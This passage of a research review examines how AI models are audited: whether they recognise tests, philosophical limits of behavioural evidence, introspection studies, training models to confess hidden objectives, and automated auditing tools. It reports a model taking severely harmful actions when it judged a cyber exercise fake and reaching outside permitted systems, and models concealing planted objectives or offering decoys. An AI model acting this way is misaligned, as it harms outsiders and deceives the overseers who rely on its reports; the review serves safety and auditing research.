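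A model that recognises a test may behave worse than it would in real use if it considers harmful actions acceptable in a simulation. Researchers often worry about the opposite, that models will behave better in tests. Anthropic ran a simulated version of the exercise 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described the situation as at least partly fake. The results therefore do not show how often these models would take such actions if they thought the situation was real.

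Test recognition also doesn't fully explain why Anthropic's earlier audits failed to predict the incidents. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. It could have missed the behaviour for that reason alone, even if Mythos 5 acted the same way in tests and in real use.

### Making tests more realistic

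The bound suggests that a respondent's behaviour can differ less between tests and real use if it has less information about which setting it is in. Evaluators could reduce that information by making tests look more like real use, making real use look more like tests, or mixing unannounced tests into real tasks.

Auditors can build realistic tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI proposed removing the last response from such a conversation and having the model under test write a new one, so the auditor does not have to invent plausible user messages. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment based on internal traffic from its coding tool Codex.

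Earlier turns in a real conversation can still contain cues that the agent is being tested, because a different model may have written them. Li and colleagues found that transcripts from Claude models looked more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models, whichever model judged them. The difference remained after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using conversations with models from the same family as the one under test, which is difficult for a company that has not released any models.

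Agents are harder to test realistically because their surroundings must respond to whatever they do. In its replication, Anthropic used an AI model to build the simulated environment, including messages supposedly from people, and acknowledged that these messages may read as machine-written. A perfectly realistic test of whether a model will attack real systems would have to give it access to some. The accidental internet access did this, with consequences for outsiders.

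Auditors also can't directly measure how much information a respondent has. They can ask the respondent, or another model, to sort tests from real conversations, and success shows there are cues to remove. Failure is weaker evidence that there are none, because the respondent may notice something the other model misses, or may sort the transcripts badly on purpose. To use the bound, an auditor needs an upper limit on the information available to the respondent, but a sorting experiment can supply only a lower limit.

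## Are there internal states that no behaviour would show?

Questions asked outside a test could expose a system that hides an internal state only during tests. We call two systems fully equivalent if they give the same output, after the same delay, for every input they could receive, in tests and in real use. Questioning cannot reveal any internal difference between fully equivalent systems. It is less clear whether they can differ in any way that matters.

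### Rearranging a network

The rearranged network in Agarwal's trilemma is fully equivalent to the original, although the two differ inside. Suppose a small neural network rates loan applicants. One of its hidden units (the units between input and output) responds to income and another to debts, and the output is the first minus the second. For one applicant the activations are (5, 2), so the output is 3. Swapping the two units along with their connections changes the activations to (2, 5), but the output is still 3, and every other applicant's output also stays the same. Agarwal points out that a layer of *d* units allows *d*! such orderings, which is more than 3.6 million for ten units.

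This difference is trivial because only the numbering of the units has changed. Each unit still receives the same signals and sends its output to the same places. If the first network has a goal, the second has it too, in units with different numbers. An auditor who reads the activations will see two different lists but has no reason to trust one network more than the other. In a more interesting case, the two systems would produce their answers in different ways.

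### Pain without pain behaviour

In *Brains and Behavior* (1965), Putnam argued against logical behaviourism, the view that statements about mental states are really statements about actual and possible behaviour. He imagined "super-spartans", who have trained themselves never to wince or scream because they disapprove of showing pain. They would still calmly admit to being in pain, so a questioner could detect it. Putnam therefore added "super-super-spartans", who pretend not even to know the word "pain". One of them may be thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, yet he behaves like someone who has never felt pain.

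Putnam concluded that pain is normally a cause of certain behaviour, not the behaviour itself. He compared it to polio, which doctors first identified by its symptoms. Once they found the virus, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had not had polio. How people in pain behave also depends on their beliefs and desires, so a strong enough wish to hide the pain can suppress its outward effects.

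Other evidence could still reveal the pain. Putnam supposed that scientists discover waves coming from human brains and find a simple way to decode them into unspoken thoughts. If the same code turned the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent complaints about pain, chance would be a very poor explanation. Similarly, scientists infer from lines in the sun's spectrum that it contains cadmium, although they have matched those lines to cadmium only on Earth.

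A change of values could also make hidden pain visible. In Putnam's story, one super-spartan adopts our customs, starts to show pain normally, and reports that it is no worse than before. People who had never felt pain would have none to start showing. The super-super-spartans are therefore fully equivalent in behaviour to painless people only if nothing anyone could say or do would change their minds about hiding pain.

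### The machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that takes every reply from a table. Its programmers first list all the conversations that people could type in an hour in which one side's replies are sensible, perhaps the replies Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. If the programmers knew exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, an hour of questions could not distinguish the machine from her. (The table would also have to store delays. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that she would probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.)

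According to Block, this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of everything clever that it prints. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but they are no evidence of his own skill at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

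The table would be impossibly large. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour-long conversation of 100 sentences. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that even 100-word conversations with a 10,000-word vocabulary would require 10⁴⁰⁰ entries.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculated the longest test such a machine could pass. He assumed that speech carries about 17 bits per second, so each extra second makes the table about 100,000 times larger. A memory the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube far smaller than any known particle), would be enough for 37 seconds. A universe ten times as old would add little more than half a second. If signals from the memory also have to arrive before the test ends, the limit falls to about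 27 seconds.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. His opponents were defining intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and that definition fails if an unintelligent thing could satisfy it. If they add that the system must avoid an exponentially growing search, they have accepted that internal processing matters. He also doubts that this addition would be enough. A computer could give a person's replies by simulating every particle in their body, and it would not need exponentially more resources for longer conversations. Block thinks that this computer would not be intelligent either, though this is more controversial than his claim that the table is not intelligent.

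The machine's size matters more to a questioner than to someone defining intelligence. Nobody can build a complete table for even a one-minute conversation, and a partial table would probably have no entry for a question its makers could not predict. A few minutes of sensible answers to unpredictable questions are therefore good evidence that the respondent is not just looking up its answers. The questioner can draw this conclusion about the respondent's inner workings from the transcript because physics limits the respondent's memory. Moore's experimenter likewise needed a limit on the number of states.

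A weaker version of this argument applies to language models. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12. Giving correct answers well beyond anything it could have stored suggests that a system does more than look them up, but does not prove what else it does.

Showing that a respondent is not a lookup table does not show that it has a mind. Some critics of the philosopher John Searle have argued that a compact program could hold such a conversation only if it represented concepts and could learn and reason. On this view, an efficient program would have a mind, but a huge table that gave the same replies would not. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson finds the idea extremely interesting but declines to endorse it.

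McDermott challenges the claim that a lookup table of stored replies is obviously unintelligent. Suppose scientists had a program that modelled a human mind. Automatic rules for speeding up programs could turn it into such a table by working out its replies in advance, without any programmer thinking of them. McDermott argues that anyone who would credit the original program with mental states should be willing to credit the table with them too. If he is right, the table is not a clear case of intelligent behaviour without intelligence.

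### The unfolding argument

Some theories of consciousness imply that two systems can behave identically even though only one is conscious. According to recurrent processing theory, consciousness arises when later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious only if φ, a number based on how its parts affect one another, is above zero. φ is always zero in a feedforward network, where signals travel in one direction only.

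Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that no experiment could support such theories, because a feedforward network can produce the same outputs as a recurrent one. Suppose a recurrent unit signals whether the number of flashes so far is odd, by combining each new flash with its own previous output. For ten flashes, we can replace it with ten units in a row, each of which combines one flash with the output of the unit before. No signal goes back, but the results are the same. More generally, networks of both kinds can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like, though the feedforward version often needs many more neurons.

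The argument has four premises:

1. The science of consciousness relies on physical measurements that depend in the end on people's reports of what they experience.
2. For every recurrent system there is a feedforward system with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell these two systems apart unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the link between the two is what they want to discover.

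A theory that accepts that the feedforward system may be conscious is wrong about what consciousness requires, while one that insists the system is unconscious makes a claim no experiment can support. Doerig and colleagues illustrate this with a feedforward implant that replaces the parts of someone's brain that process sound. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same signals as those parts did, so the person still says the rain sounds like music.

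The construction also works in reverse. Doerig and colleagues insert a recurrent module with a high φ into a feedforward network, followed by a second module that undoes the first one's effect on the output. The network's behaviour stays the same, but its φ can be as high as they like. With the right module, they can build a network that reports seeing a cat but, according to integrated information theory, experiences the smell of ham.

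Defenders of these theories mostly reject the fourth premise. They could argue that scientists can establish a link between brain activity and consciousness in people, whose reports we normally trust, and then apply it to systems whose reports cannot settle whether they are conscious. Putnam's inference about cadmium in the sun has the same form. But Putnam could rely on the super-super-spartans having brains like ours, whereas an unfolded brain lacks the feedback whose role is in dispute. In human brains, feedback and the functions it supports occur together, so human data may not show which of them consciousness depends on.

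Critics also say that the four premises would count against almost every theory of consciousness. Doerig and colleagues exempt functionalist theories such as global workspace theory, according to which a system is conscious of information when it broadcasts that information for many processes to use. Their reason is that an unfolded network can broadcast information too. But Block's table could give the same reports without broadcasting anything. If identical reports make the difference between recurrent and feedforward networks untestable, they seem to make the difference between broadcasting and looking up replies untestable too.

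Some of the dispute is about what counts as a function. *When philosophical nuance matters* suggests that proponents of the unfolding argument describe functions too coarsely, leaving out a system's internal organisation. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, classifies recurrent processing theory as functionalist because it counts the pattern of feedback as a function. *Time consciousness* attributes the disagreement to the treatment of time. Unfolding compares an input at one moment with an output at a later one, and so treats time as a series of separate steps.

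Supporters of integrated information theory accept that a feedforward network could behave exactly like a conscious system without being conscious, and they recommend starting from subjective experience rather than behaviour. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that this position undermines the theory's foundations, because the theory takes its axioms from reports of experience, and we cannot trust those reports if a system could give the same ones whatever it experienced.

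An auditor who could open the two systems would see at once which one was recurrent. Whether that difference affects experience is still disputed, and looking inside cannot settle the dispute without a theory that connects recurrence to experience.

### Asking an AI system what it feels

AI systems' reports about experience might still be informative, because most of the systems people want to ask are not known to be equivalent to anything conscious or unconscious. *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) cites a survey in which consciousness scientists preferred people's own reports to other measures of conscious perception. Only 3% of them ruled out the possibility of machines ever being conscious.

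Perez and Long nevertheless regard the self-reports of 2023 language models as worthless evidence. A model may say "I am in pain" because its training data contains such sentences written by people. Human raters may also have rewarded it for claiming feelings or for denying them. More broadly, a system trained on human behaviour can reproduce the signs of feeling we look for, whether or not it feels anything. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem.

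Perez and Long propose training models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check. For example, a model can learn to state how likely it is to answer a question correctly, and researchers can compare its estimates with its results. If it then answers new kinds of questions about itself accurately, it may have learned to consult its internal states. This ability might extend to questions about pain or desire. Researchers would also have to limit what the model learns from human writing about consciousness and remove any reward for a particular answer.

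Researchers could check a model's self-reports by testing whether its answers are consistent across contexts and whether similar models give similar answers. They could also test whether the model keeps to an answer when it encounters evidence against it. Finally, they could look inside the model for a plausible cause of the answer, such as a prediction of low reward that leads it to report pain.

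These checks could show that a report depends on an internal state and is not just an imitation of human writing, but not that the state is an experience. If researchers found that a model says "I am in pain" exactly when it expects a low reward, and that the expectation causes the statement, they would know what the model uses the word "pain" for. They would still need a theory of consciousness to say whether expecting a low reward hurts. They also could not test whether the training carries over from checkable questions to questions about experience, because nobody has an independent record of what the model feels.

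Perez and Long acknowledge that their method cannot persuade someone who thinks only living organisms can be conscious, and that the training might change the states it is supposed to reveal. The main alternative is to compare a system's design with what theories of consciousness require. This avoids the problem of imitation, but the theories disagree. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, recurrent processing theory implies that a purely feedforward network would remain unconscious however intelligent it became and whatever it said about itself.

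### Goals that make no difference to behaviour

An experience could matter to the system that has it even if it never affected what the system did. Auditors, however, usually worry about a system's goals because of what the system might do. If two systems would behave the same way on every input, a difference in their goals cannot make one more dangerous than the other as long as nobody changes either system. These inputs must include everything that could reach the systems, such as a signal that testing is over or an unexpected chance to seize power.

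An internal difference that no input would reveal can still matter if someone later modifies the systems. Suppose one model wants to help users, while another wants approval and believes that helping users is the only way to get it. If no input could change that belief, the two might always behave identically. But if a developer edited the belief directly, the second model might stop helping, while the first would keep helping.

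Systems that behave identically may respond differently to the same training, and we can show this without any assumptions about goals. Suppose two networks each have one hidden unit and multiply their input by two weights in turn. The weights are 1 and 1 in the first network, and 10 and 0.1 in the second, so both networks return their input unchanged. We then train both for one step to output 0 for an input of 1, using gradient descent on half the squared error with a learning rate of 0.001. Each weight falls by 0.001 times the other weight, so the output for that input drops to about 0.998 in the first network and about 0.9 in the second.

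| | Weights before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.999 and 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Second network | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 9.9999 and 0.09 | 0.900 |

The same training step changes the second network's output about fifty times as much. Two networks that differ only in the order of their units would still have matching outputs after this kind of training, because it treats every unit alike.

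Part of Agarwal's trilemma depends on the stronger claim that fully equivalent systems can differ in alignment if alignment requires a system to keep behaving well when its circumstances change. Agarwal supports this claim with four bodies of evidence.

| Evidence | Where the systems agree | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| A theory of how models acquire goals in training | on training inputs | in what they pursue elsewhere |
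| Game-playing agents trained to collect a coin | in the training levels | in whether they go for the coin once it has moved |
| Networks with different causal structures | on every input | in how they compute the output |
| Models with equal scores on held-out data | in their overall scores | in how they behave in deployment |

The earlier objection, that such systems behave alike at most on inputs somebody has tried, applies to three of these cases. For instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent seeking the coin behaved the same as one seeking the end of the level. They would behave differently in a level with the coin somewhere else.

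Only the networks with different causal structures agree on every input, and this evidence does not show that they ever behave differently. Agarwal argues that internal structure determines how a system behaves in unfamiliar circumstances, but networks that agree on every input also agree on unfamiliar ones. Agarwal then rules out any definition of alignment that ignores all four phenomena, arguing that it could not guarantee robust behaviour. This does not follow for fully equivalent systems, since a definition based on outputs for all inputs would already cover every change of circumstances that reaches the system as an input.

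The claim would be easier to defend if alignment also included how a system responds to further training or editing. The rescaled network would then match the original on every output but could still differ from it in a relevant way, and Agarwal's own list of changes that preserve every output includes such rescaling. An auditor could look for such differences by retraining copies of the model and observing the results, but not by asking the model more questions.

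## Does a language model know its own goals well enough to report them?

A model's honesty helps a questioner only if the model knows the answer. A model may have a goal that it cannot describe. There may also be no settled fact about its goals, in which case it can only make up an answer.

### Secrets that nobody picked

A guessing game shows how a model can talk about a choice it never made. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99 and told it to pick one secretly. A second model tried to find the number by asking yes-or-no questions. After every answer, the researchers asked the first model which number it had picked, but did so in a copy of the conversation so that the question wouldn't affect the main game. In another version, the model picked from ten words.

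If the model had really picked something, the copies should all have named the same thing. The table shows how often the named secret changed from one turn to the next.

| Model | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
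| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

GPT-4o's secret changed at least once in nearly every game. Yet an AI judge found no contradictions among the model's yes-or-no answers, so the opponent would have noticed nothing wrong.

Luo and colleagues describe this as a drifting internal goal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, replies that the model had made no choice that could drift. A model's state after reading a text depends only on its weights and that text. If a thousand copies receive the same instruction and all reply "DONE", they are in the same state, so one cannot have picked 3 while another picked 7. Any difference must arise when they later answer the question about their secret. In Shkolnikov's experiments with two open models, those answers were spread across all ten options. When the prompt stated which option was the secret, the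 models gave it about 99.9% of the probability and the drift practically disappeared.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, prove a more general result about agents that remember only the visible conversation. Suppose two possible secret words fit the conversation so far but require different replies to the next guess. The agent's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot be right in both. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret. A model that always picked "apple" after the same opening could play consistently, because its weights would supply the word each time.

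Baldelli and colleagues also tested models by copying a game of Hangman after four turns. They asked one copy for its secret word and asked other copies about words that fitted the game so far. A model passed if it confirmed only the word the first copy named. Models without private memory passed in 2–12% of games, but models that kept their hidden reasoning from earlier turns passed in 82–98%.

Some newer products do keep this reasoning, but that helps only if the model writes the secret in it. For *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026), Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT's voice mode in November 2026, in which it had to think of a five-digit number and score their guesses. It claimed to have a number every time but contradicted itself in all five games, with the first contradiction in each coming between the fourth and seventh turns.

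A better player without a secret would never be caught. For each guess, it could pick at random one of the numbers that still fit and score the guess as if that number were the secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag show that its answers have exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest player who picks a number at random beforehand, so no one can tell from the answers which player has a secret. In simulations, both kinds of game lasted 5.92 guesses on average. To prove that it has a secret, a player can publish a coded fingerprint of the number before the first guess and reveal the number at the end.

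A goal trained into a model's weights is more stable than a secret number, because the weights don't change during the conversation. But an auditor may also ask about short-lived aims, such as what the model was trying to achieve with its last answer. The model may come up with a plausible aim only after it is asked. Shkolnikov found that when a choice had entered the conversation at random, models explained it with reasons that could not have caused it.

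### Knowledge or a good guess?

People also give false reasons for their behaviour without lying. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. In other experiments, observers who only read about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants, too, were relying on common-sense theories of why people do things.

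Comparing a respondent with an outside observer can also test what a model knows about itself. A respondent has *privileged access* to an internal state if its reports draw on information that an observer with the same outside evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behaviour. After writing a sentence, a language model can sometimes estimate its "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But another model that reads the sentence estimates it just as well, so the first model's estimate is no evidence of privileged access.

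Other comparisons give mixed results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. But when Siyuan Song and colleagues asked models to judge sentences, for instance whether they were grammatical, a model's judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

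Models are not very good at describing their ordinary habits either. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHabit*, observed 18 models on 86 everyday tasks and classified their behaviour in 23 respects, such as when they asked the user questions. The models' self-descriptions matched their most common behaviour in only about half of these respects.

### Tendencies learned from examples

Models are sometimes better at reporting tendencies that researchers have recently trained into them. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of risky economic choices or insecure computer code. The examples never described these tendencies, but a model trained on insecure code could still output "The code I write is insecure" in a new conversation that contained no examples.

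The models therefore had information that was not in the conversation, but they may not have examined their own dispositions. Training on reckless choices might make a model play a reckless character, which would call itself reckless. An auditor would still get a correct answer, but this process might fail for a goal that does not fit a familiar type of character.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, avoid this problem by using random preferences. They trained models to choose products on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with randomly generated weights for five product features. For example, the character Gregor Samsa might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. In training, the models saw only pairs of products and the correct choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the models to state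 the weights as numbers. Because the weights were random, the models could not work them out from common sense.

They compared these reports with the weights implied by the model's actual choices. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

| Stage of training (Qwen3-32B) | Choices and intended weights | Reports and actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Later | 0.92 | 0.83 |

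The model had largely learned to make the right choices long before it could describe them, and nobody trained it on descriptions. Smaller models in the same family chose almost as well but never learned to report their preferences accurately. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a wrong report is a lie, since a model can act on a preference it cannot describe.

Atkinson and colleagues traced the change to where the model stored the preferences. During training, the preferences moved to earlier layers of the network, perhaps to where the model's existing mechanisms for describing things could use them. A 14-billion-parameter model could not report its preferences after ordinary training, but it did much better when the researchers trained only its first 10 to 20 layers.

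Goals that rarely affect behaviour are harder to report. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models have only a very limited ability to describe behaviour that only a narrow trigger sets off. Auditors most need a report in this case, because random questions are unlikely to hit the trigger.

Self-reports can still follow broad changes in behaviour. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become generally harmful after narrow training. The models rated themselves as more harmful than they had before that training, then as less harmful after further training corrected their behaviour. The effect was clear for models trained on trivia questions but weaker and less consistent for those trained on code.

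### Planting a thought

Researchers can also change a model's internal state directly and test whether it detects the change. Lindsey did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which reports experiments that Anthropic first published in 2025. He recorded a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) when someone asked about a word such as "dust", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern representing that concept. He added this pattern to the model's activations in a new conversation and asked whether it detected an "injected thought".

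At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. An outside reader could not have guessed the concept from the text. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so that it could not work out the answer from its own words.

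Lindsey checked whether the injections made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. They did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no". The model might also have claimed a detection because doing so let it talk about the concept. When the prompt let it discuss a concept of its choice whether or not it reported a detection, it still detected 18% of injections. But Lindsey warns that the model may have made up other details, such as how the "thought" felt.

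In another experiment, on intentions, he inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The model's reply therefore depended to some extent on a record of its earlier state, although the researcher could falsify that record.

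Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what such experiments show. In Lindsey's trials, the model's activations were either normal or altered, so a model could succeed by noticing something odd without recognising that someone had altered its activations. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but nobody altered its activations. Llama 3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injections in these trials too. Even when the models could choose the prompt as the explanation, they could not reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

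The same paper re-examines experiments in which models learned to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did as well as the models, which suggests the models did not need privileged access. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label.

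A model's ability to detect a planted concept may not help it report its goals. A planted concept stands out because it does not fit the conversation, whereas a goal from training is part of how the model normally works. A mechanism that detects anomalies might therefore never pick up such a goal.

Models may also detect more than they report. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that in Gemma 3-27B, some features of the network produce "no" by default, and other features suppress these when they detect an injection. The researchers suspected that training models to refuse requests had also taught them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the activation pattern behind refusals, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

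Suppose half of all trials include an injection. A "no" from the original Gemma lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 47%. After the change, a "no" lowers it to 28% and a "yes" raises it to 90%.

*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied that an injection had occurred, even though its activations showed clear signs of having detected it. These signs faded in the last layers, just before the model produced its answer. Showing the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the share of injections it reported from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An auditor who questioned the model without the document would have concluded that it noticed almost none of the injections.

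*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), another survey, concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but neither universal nor reliable.

### Training models to own up

If models know more than they report, developers can try to train them to report it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

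They then gave the model long tasks, with a hidden objective in its system prompt and instructions to keep that objective strictly confidential. For instance, it had to arrange travel for conference visitors while secretly booking only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model a multiple-choice question about whether it had a hidden objective, then three open questions about what the objective was.

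| Result | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting whether there was a hidden objective (F1 score) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the objective revealed | 0% | 28–100%, depending on the task |

The F1 score is 1 if the model admits every hidden objective and never confesses to one it does not have. The untrained model scored 0 because it never admitted anything. The trained model made false confessions at most 1% of the time.

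To make honesty harder, the researchers also gave the model a decoy, an innocent secondary objective that it could mention under questioning. The trained model revealed as much about the real objective as before in three of the four tasks, and mentioned the decoy in 10–32% of interrogations. The researchers also wrote the beginning of a confession for an untrained Claude Sonnet 4 to complete. Claude revealed every detail when it had no decoy, but when it had one, it mentioned the decoy in at least 97% of interrogations.

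The training worked much less well if the model learned only to admit wrong answers that someone else had written, so it apparently had to learn to make the mistakes too. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the trained model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72% before training. Some of its confessions may therefore reflect weaker obedience to the order to keep quiet, though Li, Phuong and Tan doubt that this is the main explanation.

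A more important limitation is that the hidden objective was in the prompt. The model only had to repeat something it could still read, just as Shkolnikov's models could name a secret stated in the conversation. The experiment shows that training can make a model more willing to disclose what it knows, but not that the model could describe a goal it had acquired in training. Li, Phuong and Tan acknowledge that it might not be able to.

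OpenAI applied a related idea to actions in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025). After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate account of whether it had followed its instructions. A judge rewarded this confession only for honesty, and nothing the model confessed could lower the reward for the main answer. The model often admitted to shortcomings it had concealed in its main answer, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

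Later work has tried to improve models' self-knowledge. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that training a single small addition to Gemma raised its detection of planted concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms, even for concepts it had not seen in training. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes training models to report low-level internal signals, where researchers can check whether the signal causes the report.

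### Reports that nobody can check

All these methods need someone who knows the right answer. Developers can reward true reports only if they can tell which reports are true, but they usually want reports because they have no other way to find out.

Suppose one model has learned to report the truth about itself, and another has learned to report whatever its grader will believe. If both have deleted a file and the grader has a log of the deletion, both admit it. If both have goal B, but the grader has no evidence of this and would believe they have goal A, the first reports B and the second reports A. As long as training includes only questions the grader can check, both models earn the same reward, so the reward cannot favour the honest one. The researcher Paul Christiano has called facts that a model knows but its overseers cannot reliably extract "inaccessible information".

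Which rule a model learns then depends on how training generalises. One reason to expect honesty is that a model that tells the truth does not need to keep track of what the grader knows. There is also some evidence from *Spilling the Beans*, where honesty about school-level facts carried over to very different tasks in which the prompt demanded secrecy. But the researchers had written the objectives in those tasks, so they already knew them. Any test of whether honesty generalises has to use questions with known answers, so it cannot directly measure honesty on questions whose answers are unknown.

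A confession can also include details that a grader can check. If a model reports which file it deleted, the grader can look for that file, which is much easier than searching for unknown misconduct. This helps with actions that leave traces, but if a model confesses to having goal B and has never acted on it, the grader may have no evidence to check.

Graders who are wrong about the answer punish honest reports. Li, Phuong and Tan tested something similar with exam questions so hard that GPT-4.1 consistently got them wrong. When they trained the model to label its answers according to the facts, which contradicted what it seemed to believe, most of the honesty about hidden objectives disappeared. Much of it returned when they trained the model to label its answers according to its own beliefs, even though those labels were false. Similarly, developers who wrongly believe that a model has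 no goals of its own might train it to deny having any.

Researchers can create more cases where they know the right answer by planting goals in a model, training it to report some of them and testing it on the others. If it correctly reports kinds of planted goals it wasn't trained to report, it has learned more than a list of answers. But a goal that arose by accident could still differ from all the planted ones. The model might store that goal where it affects choices but not reports, as seems to have happened with the preferences of Atkinson's model at the earlier stage of training.

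## How well do interviews work on models whose secret is known?

Researchers can test interview audits by planting a secret in a model and seeing whether an auditor who doesn't know the secret can discover it. Ideally the auditor also questions clean models, which have no planted secret, because an auditor who reports a hidden goal in every model would catch all the real ones without being able to tell which models have them. Many tests, however, include only models with secrets.

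### How audits are run in 2026

The auditor can be a person or another language model. Researchers comparing methods mostly use AI auditors, because human auditors are scarce and can't repeat a test once they know the secret.

A common procedure starts from a "seed", a short description of a scenario. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the model being tested (the target), and a judge model reads the transcript and scores how worrying or strange the target's behaviour was. Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in 2025, works this way. In one study it ran 106 seeds three times on each target, with up to 15 turns per conversation, and kept the 50 transcripts with the highest scores.

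If the target is an agent, the auditor also has to simulate its surroundings. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the auditor can invent tools for the target and make up the results as the target uses them. It can also return to an earlier point or start again without the target noticing. As with Moore's sealed machines, this lets it try questions that would otherwise interfere with one another. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts from an existing conversation instead. The auditor takes over from the user for a fixed number of turns and is instructed to act like that user. This probably makes the test harder for the target to recognise, but it leaves less room for probing questions.

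Scores from these audits don't always measure the target's behaviour. One judge in *Improving Evaluation Realism* grades the auditor, and gives high marks for a competent attempt to provoke a behaviour even if the target never shows it. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an automated auditor elicits can also depend on the context it receives. One version of its auditor could read transcripts of the target's earlier work on a published benchmark.

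Developers use audits to decide what to report about a new model. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a red-teaming agent found several notable behaviours that Anthropic then described in its alignment assessment of Claude 4. When an audit finds nothing, readers need to be cautious, as OpenAI recommends in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. Tests with planted secrets help to show how cautious they need to be.

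### AuditBench

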